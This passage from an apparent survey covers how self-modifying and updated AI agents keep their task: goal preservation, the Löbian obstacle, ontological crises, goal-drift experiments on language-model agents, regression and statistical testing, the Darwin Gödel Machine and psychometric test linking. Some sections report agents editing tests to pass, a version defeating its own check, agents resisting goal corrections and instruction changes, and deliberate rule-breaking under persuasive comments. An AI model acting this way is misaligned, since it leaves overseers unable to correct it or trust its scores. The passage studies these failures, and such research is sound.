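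A realistic agent can also keep its goal and still fail at its task. Everitt and colleagues point out that their result doesn't rule out the chess agent altering the program that reports who won. Similarly, an agent whose goal is a passing test suite can keep that goal and edit the tests so that they pass.

Realistic agents protect mistaken goals as firmly as good ones. If developers try to add security to a goal that left it out, the agent will resist, because the corrected agent would do worse by the original goal. Everitt and colleagues give two related problems. An agent that is supposed to learn its goal gradually may prefer to stop learning, and one that has to try unpromising actions to learn about the world may remove the part of itself that makes it try them. These problems are serious for anyone who wants to use this view to keep an agent on task, because the agent protects the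 approximation the developers wrote down rather than the true objective they want it to serve.

### Trusting a successor that reasons equally well

A realistic agent has to predict its successor's behaviour, and a Gödel machine has to prove things about it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, found a logical difficulty with such proofs when the successor reasons as strongly as the agent. They call an agent "tiling" if it will approve building agents very like itself, with similar goals, so that the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

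Consider an agent that takes an action only if it can prove, in some formal theory $T$, that the action is safe. It is deciding whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check the successor's actions one by one, because they will depend on observations that nobody has made yet. It does know that the successor will act only when $T$ proves an action safe. To conclude that those actions will really be safe, it needs to prove, for every statement $\varphi$ of this kind:

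$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } \varphi, \text{ then } \varphi \text{ is true}$$

The agent already acts on whatever $T$ proves, but by Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, $T$ can prove this conditional only for statements that it can already prove outright. If $T$ proved the conditional for "0 = 1", for example, it would also prove that 0 = 1. This limit, known as the Löbian obstacle, means that a consistent agent can't give a general proof that its successor's reasoning is sound, even though the successor reasons exactly as it does.

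An agent with a stronger theory can prove that a weaker one is sound, so it could approve a successor that uses the weaker theory. But each version could then prove less than the one before, and after enough changes the theory would be too weak to use. One of the technical workarounds Yudkowsky and Herreshoff offer uses a theory containing a symbol $\kappa$, which stands for an unspecified number of remaining levels of trust. The agent trusts the successor's proofs with $\kappa - 1$ in place of $\kappa$. Because $\kappa$ has no fixed value, the agent and the successor can use the same written theory. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regard this as only a partial solution to the underlying puzzle.

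A simpler response is to leave part of the system unchanged. A commenter on *Seeking collaborators*, a call for work on tiling agents, asks how much the obstacle matters and prefers research that assumes a "fixed meta level" beneath a very capable agent. Schmidhuber similarly expects a Gödel machine to often just speed up parts of its proof searcher instead of replacing it. He also suggests that machines that use probabilities avoid some consistency problems, because a prediction made with less than certainty can fail without causing a contradiction.

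Today's language-model agents or their developers test successors rather than proving them sound, so Löb's theorem doesn't explain any failure seen so far in these agents. It does limit how much assurance self-judgement could ever provide. An agent that gives up on proof still needs a good estimate of what a successor will do, which is hardest to get when the successor is more capable than the agent.

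### When the goal's terms disappear

An agent's goal may also refer to things that its successor no longer believes in. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists. In his example, an agent with a classical model of physics aims to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and it is no longer obvious how to evaluate any state by the old goal. Judging the new model by the present goal doesn't help here, because the goal first has to be translated into the terms of the new model.

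A related difficulty arises in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), where the goal is for a person named John Smith to be healthy, but the agent's learned model may contain nothing that matches that description. Defining the goal over the agent's raw inputs, such as a reward signal, would avoid the problem because these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the signal is only a stand-in for the changes in the world that people want, and the agent may manipulate it.

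His own proposal is to build a map $\phi$ from the states of the new model to those of the old one and then apply the old utility function to the result. A new state may correspond to several old ones, each with some probability. He also builds a map in the other direction, and chooses the two maps so that each model can stand in for the other when predicting the effects of actions and what the agent will observe.

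In de Blanc's test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five cells. The best map found in ten runs matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second cell with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It split the new middle cell about equally between the old second and third cells. The translated goal gives 1 for the right-hand end and 0 elsewhere, as one would hope.

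But if the original goal was to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map keeps that cell's utility at 1 and also gives the middle cell a utility of 0.503. The agent now values the middle cell about half as much as its goal, though nobody chose this, as a side effect of fitting the two models together. De Blanc presents the method as ad hoc, and it is too slow for large models. It also assumes that the agent's sensors and actions stay the same. Everitt and colleagues likewise keep the set of actions in the world fixed, so neither approach covers a bug-fixing agent that gains a browser.

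Sometimes an exact translation is possible. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a "linear ontology translation" as a linear function that recovers the features of one model from those of another, for every course of events. If an agent used to count all repaired bugs and now counts repaired security bugs and other repaired bugs separately, adding the two new counts gives the old one.

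An exact translation also preserves the old model's blind spots. For example, an agent might have classed a program as working whenever it passed the tests, while its new model has a separate class for programs that pass but crash under heavy load. Combining the two classes of passing programs gives exactly the old class of "working" programs, so the agent would still value a program that crashes as highly as one that doesn't. Its users would probably want it to use the new distinction, but they would then be deciding what the old goal should have meant, which the agent's present goal can't determine.

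### Whether language-model agents hold to a goal

The theory assumes an explicit utility function, which language-model agents don't have. They usually get a goal from written instructions in their prompt, but training has also given them tendencies that may conflict with that goal. Researchers have therefore measured whether these agents keep following their instructions.

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, made four models from 2024 manage an investment portfolio in a simulation. The instructions told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and the available stocks forced a choice between the two. News articles and emails then pushed the agent towards the other goal, though they never directly told it to change. The researchers repeated each experiment with 20 random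 seeds and compared it with runs without pressure:

$$\text{drift} = \max(0,\ \phi_b - \phi_e)$$

Here $\phi_b$ is the share of the available budget that the agent invested in line with its goal when it was not under pressure, and $\phi_e$ is the share when it was. If $\phi_b$ is 80% and $\phi_e$ is 60%, the drift is 0.2.

When the instructions only stated the goal, drift after 30 trading quarters ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for agents told to maximise profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 for agents told to minimise emissions. Drift was much lower when the instructions added that this was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other goal.

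In a harder test, the agent was told to pursue profit for between 2 and 64 quarters as a step towards reducing emissions, and then to switch back. Most agents drifted more after a longer first phase, and they were worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the steadiest model, never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs. But in the hardest condition even it failed to sell many of its old holdings, scoring 0.72 on a separate measure of drift through inaction.

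To find the cause, the researchers replaced the first phase with filler text of the same length. Drift mostly fell, so distance from the instructions wasn't the main problem. When they replaced the agents' earlier responses with meaningless sentences, drift grew with the number of examples, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behaviour. Many of the correlations behind this explanation weren't statistically significant. In a further experiment, the researchers wiped the record of the first phase but left the portfolio as it was, and drift no longer increased with the length of that phase.

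This last result suggests that the drift came from the record of the run and hadn't changed the agent itself, so a fresh run would start without it. Drift could still spread to later versions if a system saved such records in its memory or used them as training data.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) tested whether models continue another model's drift when they take over its work. In the same trading simulation, newer models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed almost no drift over 30 quarters of pressure. The researchers then gave them the record of a run in which an older model, GPT-4o mini, had already drifted, and asked them to continue for ten more quarters. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had been steady on their own, continued the drift. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the goal in the instructions.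 So testing a new version from a fresh start may not predict how it behaves when it takes over an old version's unfinished work.

In another experiment, Menon and colleagues let an agent pursue profit for 15 quarters and then edited its instructions to make lower emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. Resistance to a change is weak evidence that an agent has judged the change by its present goal. The behavior of these agents appears to fit Omohundro's prediction that an agent will hold on to its goal when someone tries to change it, but they may have failed to notice the edit or continued the pattern in the record.

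Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, studied the question in coding agents. Their agents completed 12 programming tasks in a row, in random order, under a standing rule that favoured one value over another. The three pairs of values were efficiency and security, convenience and security, and usefulness of data and privacy. In half the conditions, the code contained comments with arguments against the rule, sometimes written as warnings from colleagues or auditors. The researchers ran each condition ten times with each of three models and checked the code automatically for violations.

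One rule required the agents to save time by relying on a stored login check instead of repeating the check before sensitive operations. When the comments favoured security, GPT-5 mini broke this rule in every run by the ninth task. It also went from no violations to almost constant ones when comments opposed a rule to export users' records without anonymising them. When the rules protected security or privacy and the comments opposed them, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 almost always obeyed the rules. But Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes deliberately broke the privacy rule after reading comments about the value of complete data.

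The codebases were small and the rules somewhat artificial. Some apparent violations without pressure may have been mistakes, since a language model used as a second grader to look for deliberate violations didn't confirm them. But the one-sided pattern is hard to explain by forgetfulness alone. It looks as though GPT-5 mini learned to prefer security in training and the comments gave it reasons to act on that preference.

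This makes it unclear whether the agent's "present goal" is the written rule or the preference that training produced. GPT-5 mini drifted away from the rule, but it may have been acting on the preference all along. Developers who retrain a model without changing its instructions could therefore change the goal it acts on. A new prompt could also change what the agent does without changing its trained preferences.

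None of these studies let an agent accept or reject changes to its own goal. A direct test would offer an agent modifications, including some that raise its score by making it pursue something else, and record which ones it adopts. The closest evidence is a 2024 experiment by Greenblatt and others, which Arike and colleagues cite as showing that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values even when no prompt tells them to. If agents do this, they are protecting the goals that training gave them, which may not match the ones their developers wrote down.

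## The view that a fixed outside test settles it

Software engineers usually compare two versions of a program by running both on the same set of tests, without asking what either version is trying to do. On this view, two versions of an agent have the same task as long as the same tests decide success under the same conditions, and neither the agent nor its improvement loop can alter the tests or the grader. The agent may then change its weights, its prompts or even its method of rewriting itself without changing the task.

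This view avoids some of the problems with the previous two. Nobody has to write a reward function for good software or work out which goal the agent is pursuing. The agent can't raise its score by editing the tests. Anyone who has the tests can repeat the comparison, including people who don't trust the developers. But the comparison depends entirely on how good the tests are.

### Regression tests and the oracle problem

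Regression testing means rerunning old tests after a change to find out whether anything that used to work has stopped working. Each report's test suite checks the program after the bug-fixing agent repairs it. The 100 reports and their suites together also serve as regression tests for the agent itself, and the developers rerun all of them whenever they change it.

Somebody first has to decide which outputs are right, and this is often hard. Testers call this the oracle problem. If a user reports that a program loses its settings after an update, many repairs could be correct. A test suite written around the published repair may reject a good alternative because its error message is worded differently. It may also accept a repair that handles only the one case in the tests.

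Differential testing partly avoids this problem by giving two programs the same inputs and comparing how they behave. The developers can apply the old agent's repair to one copy of the program and the new agent's repair to another, then feed both copies thousands of random inputs. If the first copy handles an empty settings file and the second crashes, they have found a regression that nobody wrote a test for. But a difference doesn't show which repair is wrong, and the method misses any mistake both repairs share.

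Metamorphic testing uses relations that should hold between the results for related inputs. For example, renaming a variable throughout a program or listing the agent's tools in a different order shouldn't affect whether the agent can repair the program. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for regression testing of agents, proposes comparing how often each version breaks such relations. If the old version's success depends on variable names in 2% of cases and the new version's in 15%, the new version is probably less reliable, and we can infer this without knowing the correct repairs. An agent that makes the same mistake under every variable name would pass, so these relations can only supplement other tests.

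Developers can also build regression tests from past failures, but an agent rarely repeats a failure exactly. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) records every model call, tool call and routing decision in a run, then replays some of them from the record and runs the others with new code. In one simulated incident, an agent meant to sell about $1,000 of shares sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. Replaying the model's faulty order against a revised trading tool shows whether the new tool blocks it.

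Their tests rejected the faulty code and accepted the corrected code in all six incidents they built. They also made 192 small alterations to the corrected tools, and the tests caught 51 of them. Another 110 made no difference on the one recorded input, so no test based on these recordings could have caught them. The remaining 31 changed details that the tests ignored, such as a status label. The method suits changes to tools and code, but if the developers retrain the model, they have to run its calls live, and the results vary again.

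### Testing an agent whose results vary

An ordinary program usually gets the same result each time it runs a given test, but an agent with a 60% chance of repairing a bug may succeed today and fail tomorrow even though nobody has changed it. Bhardwaj therefore tests the agent's pass rate over repeated runs and allows a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive.

Suppose the developers require an 85% success rate on a certain bug, and the agent repairs it in 45 of 50 runs. The 95% confidence interval for its true success rate is about 79% to 96%. Since this range includes 85%, the result is inconclusive. If the agent succeeds at the same rate over 200 runs, repairing the bug in 180 of them, the interval starts just above 85% and the agent passes.

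Comparing two versions takes more runs. If the old version's true rate is $p_b$ and the new version's is $p_c$, the number of runs needed of each version to detect a fall of $\delta$ is about

$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta})^2\,[\,p_b(1-p_b)+p_c(1-p_c)\,]}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the chance of a false alarm, $\beta$ is the chance of missing a real fall, and the $z$ terms are the matching points on the normal curve. For a fall from 90% to 80%, with $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives $8.57 \times 0.25 / 0.01$, or about 215 runs of each version for a single bug. Bhardwaj estimates that even 100 runs of each of 50 test cases would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for complex agents that use the most capable models.

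To avoid alarms over trivial differences, Bhardwaj's rule reports a regression only if the observed fall is also at least $\delta$. But when the true fall is exactly $\delta$, the observed fall is smaller than $\delta$ about half the time, so the rule catches only about half of such regressions, not the 90% promised by the accompanying theorem. Developers who want to catch ten-point falls therefore need to set the minimum observed fall well below ten points.

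Sequential testing saves runs by stopping as soon as the evidence is strong enough. Bhardwaj uses Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which compares two hypotheses, for example that the agent repairs a bug 90% of the time or only 80% of the time. The test keeps a running score that starts at zero. A failed run adds $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ because failure is twice as likely under the second hypothesis. A successful run subtracts $\ln(0.9/0.8) \approx 0.118$ because success is slightly less likely under that hypothesis.

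With the same error rates as before, the test stops with a result of "regression" once the score reaches 2.89, or "no regression" once it falls to −2.25. Five failures in a row are enough for the first result, and 20 successes in a row are enough for the second. The test takes about 54 runs on average whichever hypothesis is true, compared with about 100 for a test of fixed length. In Bhardwaj's experiments, with five models and three kinds of work, sequential testing cut the number of runs by 78%.

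Bhardwaj also summarises each run in 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and what it cost. Comparing these profiles had an 86% chance of detecting changes in behaviour that comparing passes and failures never detected. But an agent that starts using its tools in a different order hasn't necessarily become worse. If the fixed tests define success, a changed profile is only a reason to look more closely.

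Testing many bugs separately also produces false alarms. If nothing has changed and each of 100 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about five will show a regression. Bhardwaj applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, under which the strongest of 100 results is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.05/100. This controls false alarms but makes real regressions on single bugs much harder to establish.

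### Regressions that an average hides

Developers could avoid that problem by testing only the overall score, but that score can stay the same while the agent gets much worse at something important. Suppose 10 of the 100 bugs concern security. If the old version repairs 9 of these and 51 of the others, and the new version repairs 3 and 57, both score 60.

An intermediate approach is to test groups of related cases, or "slices". If the two versions were equally good at security bugs, a fall from 9 to 3 would happen by chance only about 1% of the time. That is fairly strong evidence if the developers had decided in advance to check security. If they had checked ten slices and picked the worst, correcting for multiple comparisons would require a p-value of 0.5% or less, and the fall would not be statistically significant. Smaller slices locate a problem more precisely, but each provides less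 evidence.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, recommend choosing the slices by the kind of harm a failure would cause. In their example, a company requires generated database code to pass more than 95% of its tests, all JSON data to be correctly formatted, and generated code to have no security violations. A new model that misses any of these requirements goes to review before the company adopts it, even if its average score is high.

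A test of this approach on seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 to Opus 4.6, used 25 programming prompts. Code for databases and authentication stayed fairly stable across models, but structured output varied a good deal. On JSON tasks, Sonnet 4.5 returned errors too early, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.5 raised different types of error, and Opus 4.5 also wrapped its outputs in extra metadata. Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript when the prompt called for Python. When a prompt had missing data, Haiku 3.5 produced the JSON anyway, while Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 returned empty JSON, citing security concerns.

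In the last case, the change in behaviour isn't clearly a regression. A program that expects data would break on an empty result, but refusing to invent the data may be the better behaviour. A fixed test gives a clear result here only because someone has already decided which behaviour passes.

Chishti and colleagues also found that a database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect the provider had silently changed something, but ordinary variation could also explain the result, since they ran each prompt only three to five times. They worked by hand through a web interface and chose their thresholds by intuition, so the study shows that such changes happen but not how often. Comparing versions by name has a practical weakness, because a provider can change a model or how it runs without changing the name.

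*CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) forms slices automatically. It describes each attempt to repair a bug by ten measurements, such as the share of steps the agent spent on testing and how often it moved between stages of the work. A search program then looks for slices, which are groups of at least five bugs with similar measurements that the old version either mostly repaired or mostly failed to repair. After a change, the developers run the new version on a few bugs from each slice and use the results to decide which slices to test first. This found worsened slices sooner than testing them in random order.

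The researchers compared versions of one agent on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from 12 Python projects:

| Change to the agent | Resolved before | Resolved after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 replaced by Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% | 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced by Claude Opus 4.5 | 71.4% | 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| New instructions for submitting work | 56.4% | 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
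| New format for commands | 37.8% | 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

In three of the four cases, the average rose while some slices got worse. The number of worse slices probably overstates the damage. Muse and colleagues count a slice as worse if it has even one more failure than before, and they chose the slices partly by the old version's results. If the old version repaired every bug in a slice, that slice can't improve, so random variation can only make it look worse. Running the old version a second time would show how many slices appear to get worse when nothing has changed.

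### Fixed tests for agents that rewrite themselves

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses test results in place of the proofs that Schmidhuber's design requires. The system starts from a simple coding agent, a frozen language model with tools for running commands and editing files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks a version of the agent from its archive, favouring versions that score well and have few descendants. The chosen version examines records of its own test attempts, proposes an improvement and writes it into its own code.

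On SWE-bench, the new version first attempts ten problems. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising versions go on to a total of 200. Every version that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent, so the test guides the search without strictly deciding which versions are kept. The score fell at two steps in the best agent's line of descent. The agents can't change the benchmark, the rules of the archive or the way the system picks parents.

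The best score on SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. Among other changes, the agents learned to edit parts of files instead of replacing whole files, and to make several attempts and choose the best one. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 problems that guided the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. A smaller gain on the full benchmark is to be expected, because the version that scores best of many on 50 problems does so partly by luck.

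The agents also did better on tests that played no part in the search. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. The agent developed on Polyglot gained less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with 20% for the starting agent. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the improved harness scored 59.5% on SWE-bench and the original harness scored 19%. Much of the gain therefore came from the harness and not just from its fit with one model. But in a separate run one version defeated its own check, so keeping a test out of an agent's reach still takes care.

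The Darwin Gödel Machine also has a fixed method for turning test records into instructions for the next rewrite. In *Hyperagents* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues made this method editable too. A "hyperagent" is a single program that contains one agent that performs the task and another that can rewrite the program, including its own code. In the main experiments, the tasks, the evaluation procedure, the language models and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed. The agents cannot access the final test problems.

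On the full Polyglot benchmark, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to a median of 26.7% over five runs, roughly matching the earlier system. They also improved outside programming. In one domain, agents predicted whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and accuracy on unseen papers rose from 0 to 71%, compared with 63% for an existing reviewing agent. The starting score of 0 is misleading because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. In another domain, agents wrote reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. They practised on walking forward and were tested on making the robot raise its body as high as possible. The test score rose from 0.060 to 0.372, slightly above the 0.348 achieved by using the test's own measure as the reward.

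A fixed test can also measure whether the rewriting procedure has improved. Zhang and colleagues moved hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robot rewards to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the rewriting part and gave it 50 attempts to produce a better grading agent. The best agents it produced had a median accuracy of 63%, compared with 0 for the original rewriting part. Moving only the rewriting part gave a gain of 62 points, compared with 10 points from moving only the part that performs the task.

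This experiment is good evidence for the fixed-test view. The agents and their methods of improvement had both changed a great deal, but the same problems and expert grades still gave a meaningful comparison. The advantage was mostly in speed, however. When the old and new hyperagents both continued rewriting themselves for 200 rounds, they reached 61% and 64%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

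### How large a gain is enough

Neither system requires a new version to keep what its parent could do. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* proposes adding this requirement through a method called Two-Gate, for agents that change their harness but keep the same language model. One gate requires enough improvement on tasks that the current version fails. The other limits how much results may change on "retained" tasks, which the current version already does correctly.

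To derive the rule for a single update, score every attempt between 0 and 1, and let $J$ be an agent's average expected score over its users' tasks. For a task $t$, let $\psi(t)$ be the current version's chance of failing, and let $d(t)$ be the new version's expected score minus the current one's. The average of $\psi(t)$ is the failure rate $Z$. Since $\psi(t)$ and $1-\psi(t)$ add up to 1, we can split the total change into two parts:

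$$J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\psi(t)\,d(t)]}_{L} + \mathbb{E}[(1-\psi(t))\,d(t)]$$

The first part, $L$, is the contribution from failed tasks. The second part equals $1-Z$ times the average change on retained tasks. A task that the current version completes 70% of the time counts mostly as retained and partly as failed. If the average size of the change on retained tasks, ignoring its direction, is at most $\delta$, then the worst case is that every change is a loss. The second part is then no lower than $-(1-Z)\delta$, so

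$$J_{\text{new}} - J_{\text{old}} \ge L - (1-Z)\,\delta$$

Suppose the bug-fixing agent fails 40% of the time, so $Z = 0.4$, and the developers permit an average change of 0.05 on retained tasks. The loss on those tasks is at most $0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03$, so the contribution from failed tasks has to exceed 0.03 to guarantee an overall gain. A contribution of 0.08 guarantees a gain of at least 0.05. Out of 100 bugs, the new version repairs 8 of the 40 that the old one missed and loses at most 3 of the 60 that it repaired, for a net gain of at least 5.

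The limit on changes can rule out a version that is much better overall. A version could score 80 by keeping 52 of the original 60 repairs and adding 28 new ones. It would lose 8 of the 60, an average change of 0.13, and so fail the second gate despite a net gain of 20 repairs. Whether it should be rejected depends on how much users rely on the lost repairs.

In practice the developers have only estimates of these quantities. If $\tau$ is the required contribution and each $\varepsilon$ is a bound on the error in an estimate, the guaranteed gain becomes

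$$g = \tau - \varepsilon_L - (1-\hat Z+\varepsilon_Z)(\delta+\varepsilon_D)$$

The rule accepts a new version if the estimated contribution is at least $\tau$, the estimated change on retained tasks is at most $\delta$, and $g$ is positive. In the example, errors of up to 0.01 in each estimate reduce the guaranteed gain from 0.05 to about 0.033. Errors of 0.03 make $g$ slightly negative, so the rule accepts nothing. Estimating the 40% failure rate alone to within 0.03 with 95% confidence takes about 1,000 independent runs.

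If the error bounds hold with high probability, the rule is correspondingly unlikely to accept a version whose true gain is below $g$. Another theorem extends this guarantee to many successive updates. The guarantee for one update assumes that scores lie between 0 and 1, the scoring rule stays the same, and the mix of users' tasks doesn't depend on which version they have. The developers also need to draw their test problems from that mix and collect new reference results after each accepted update, because the sets of failed and retained tasks change.

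The guarantee applies directly to the score and only indirectly to the true objective. If the score for any result can be off by up to 0.02, the difference between two versions' scores can be off by up to 0.04. A guaranteed gain of 0.05 in the score then guarantees a gain of only 0.01 in the true objective.

The second gate also limits only the average change. If 6 of the 60 retained repairs concern security, the 3 permitted losses could all come from those 6, and the agent would lose half its security repairs. The theory includes a stricter version that limits the average change in every group above a chosen size, but this version needs more test runs when the smallest protected group is small.

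### The ceiling of the rule

As an agent improves, it has fewer failures left to correct, but the permitted loss on retained tasks remains. Suppose an agent repairs 96 of 100 bugs. A perfect successor would gain 4. A permitted change of 0.05 on the 96 retained repairs allows a loss of up to 4.8, which is more than the gain, so Two-Gate can't accept the perfect successor even though it loses nothing.

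In general, the rule can validate a further improvement only while

$$J_{\text{old}} < 1 - (1-Z)\,\delta - \varepsilon$$

where $\varepsilon$ combines the evaluation errors. With $Z = 0.4$ and $\delta = 0.05$ the limit is 0.97, less the errors. But the failure rate falls as the agent improves, which lowers the limit. If every attempt scores either 0 or 1, then $Z = 1 - J_{\text{old}}$, and the agent gets stuck at $1/1.05$, or about 95%, even with perfect measurement.

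This ceiling comes from the rule, not the agent. An alternative rule in the same paper subtracts the new version's measured losses, plus an allowance for error, instead of the largest permitted loss. It can accept the perfect successor if the developers measure precisely enough, but smaller remaining gains take more runs to confirm. In the worst case, the number of runs must grow at least in proportion to $1/u$, where $u$ is the distance from a perfect score. The paper's proposed test design needs many more runs. The number of test problems and the number of runs on each problem both grow roughly as $1/u^2$, so the total number of runs grows roughly as $1/u^4$.

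Weak evidence can also stop progress long before an agent reaches the ceiling. In an experiment on DS-1000, a set of data-science programming problems, a language model proposed 288 changes to an agent's harness. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* reports that between 26% and 39% of them, depending on how the model generated them, met a fairly loose target in repeated runs on separate problems. A gate with 48 validation problems in each setting accepted only two of the 288. It rejected one change with an estimated contribution of 0.146 because the lower confidence limit was 0.038, below the required 0.05. Further runs confirmed that this change raised the average score on the separate problems by at least 0.056.

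## The view that scores must measure the same ability

Fixed tests become less useful over time, because a strong agent leaves its successors little room to improve on its score and public problems tend to leak into training data. Developers then want to replace some of the problems, but they can't if versions can be compared only on an unchanged test. Examination boards have the same difficulty, since they set new questions every year and still have to compare this year's candidates with last year's. Their methods come from psychometrics, the study of how to measure abilities.

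On the psychometric view, two versions of an agent can take different tests as long as the scores measure the same ability on a common scale. Equally able versions then have the same expected score on either test. In one respect, this is stricter than requiring a fixed test. If some problems become easier for a reason unrelated to the ability, such as a leak, the scores are no longer comparable even though the test has not changed.

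### Separating ability from difficulty

A raw score mixes the ability of the agent with the difficulty of the problems. Item response models separate them. In the two-parameter model, the chance that an agent of ability $\theta$ solves an item, meaning a single test problem, is

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + \exp(-a(\theta - b))}$$

Here $b$ is the item's difficulty, on the same scale as ability, and $a$ is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. An agent whose ability equals $b$ succeeds half the time. An agent whose ability is one unit higher than $b$ succeeds 73% of the time if $a = 1$, and 88% if $a = 2$.

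The bug-fixing agent that repairs 90% of easy bugs and 40% of hard ones scored 60 on one mix of bugs and 80 on an easier mix. If every bug has a discrimination of 1 and the agent's ability is set at 0, the easy bugs have a difficulty of about −2.2 and the hard ones about 0.4, and both scores give the same ability, 0. A version of the agent that scored 80 on the harder mix would have an ability of about 1.2.

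Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so researchers give the items to many agents and find the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the successes and failures. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) compares the two-parameter model with two common alternatives. The one-parameter (Rasch) model gives every item the same discrimination, and the three-parameter model adds a chance of guessing correctly.

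The two-parameter model also implies that a test becomes less precise as agents come to solve nearly all of its items. Each item contributes $a^2P(1-P)$ to the information about an agent's ability, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information. With $a = 1$, a hundred items that the agent solves half the time give a standard error of 0.2. If it solves each of them 95% of the time, the standard error is 0.46.

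### Measurement invariance

For scores to be comparable, the items have to work in the same way for the agents being compared. Measurement invariance states this exactly. Once an agent's ability is known, its version makes no further difference to its chance of any result $X$ on an item:

$$P(X \mid \theta, \text{version}) = P(X \mid \theta)$$

Psychometricians usually distinguish four levels. Take two groups of bug-fixing agents, one with a web browser and one without:

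- Configural invariance requires that the same items depend on the same ability in both groups. It fails if the bugs test diagnosis in one group and skill at searching in the other.
- Metric invariance adds that each item has the same discrimination in both groups.
- Scalar invariance adds that each item is equally difficult for both. Researchers need this level before they can compare the average abilities of the groups.
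- Strict invariance adds that the unexplained variation in each item's score is the same. This matters mainly for items with graded marks.

An item violates invariance, or shows differential item functioning, when agents of equal ability have different chances of solving it depending on their group. Developers can look for this by running two versions of an agent many times on each bug. If every discrimination is 1 and the new version's ability is 1.2 higher, its odds of success should be about 3.3 times the old version's on every bug. A repair rate of 40% on one bug should rise to 69%, and a rate of 10% on another should rise to 27%. If the rate on the second bug rises to 95% instead, the difference in ability doesn't explain the result. The bug's fix may have leaked, or the new version may have gained a skill that suits that bug.

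If every bug had become easier by the same amount, this check would miss it, because the results would look exactly like a gain in ability. To tell the two apart, developers need some items they have other reasons to trust.

### Linking two tests by anchors

The scale of an item response model has no natural zero. Adding 0.5 to every ability and every difficulty does not change the predictions, so researchers who fit two tests separately will get two scales with different zeros. They can use anchors, items that appear in both tests, to convert one scale to the other.

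Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the old scale and −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5 on the new one:

| | Old scale | New scale | New scale after a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| First anchor | −1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Second anchor | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Third anchor | 1 | 0.5 | −1.0 |
| Average | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Amount to add to new abilities | | 0.5 | 1.0 |

The anchors average 0 on the old scale and −0.5 on the new, so the developers add 0.5 to every ability on the new test. A version with an ability of 1.0 on the new scale has an ability of 1.5 on the old one.

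Suppose that the answer to the third anchor has leaked and the anchor appears at −1.0. The average falls to −1.0, the developers add 1.0, and the same version gets 2.0. They would then expect it to succeed 73% of the time on an old item with a difficulty of 1, but the true figure is 62%. The error also inflates the estimated ability of every other version on the new scale, including versions that never saw the leaked answer.

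Some linking methods match the spread of the anchors as well as their average. That helps when the new scale uses larger or smaller units, but here the leak has halved the spread, and such a method would give 4.0. Taking the median is safer. The amounts to add, calculated separately from each of the three anchors, are 0.5, 0.5 and 2.0, so the median is still 0.5. The median would fail if two of the three anchors had leaked.

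### Whether items keep their difficulty

Linking assumes that an anchor is equally difficult wherever it appears, apart from a shift of the whole scale. Researchers can check this with translated tests, because translators try to keep each question the same. Dhar and colleagues fitted item response models separately to each language version of two benchmarks. One has 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages and was attempted by 102 language models. The other has 400 general questions in seven languages and was attempted by 103 models.

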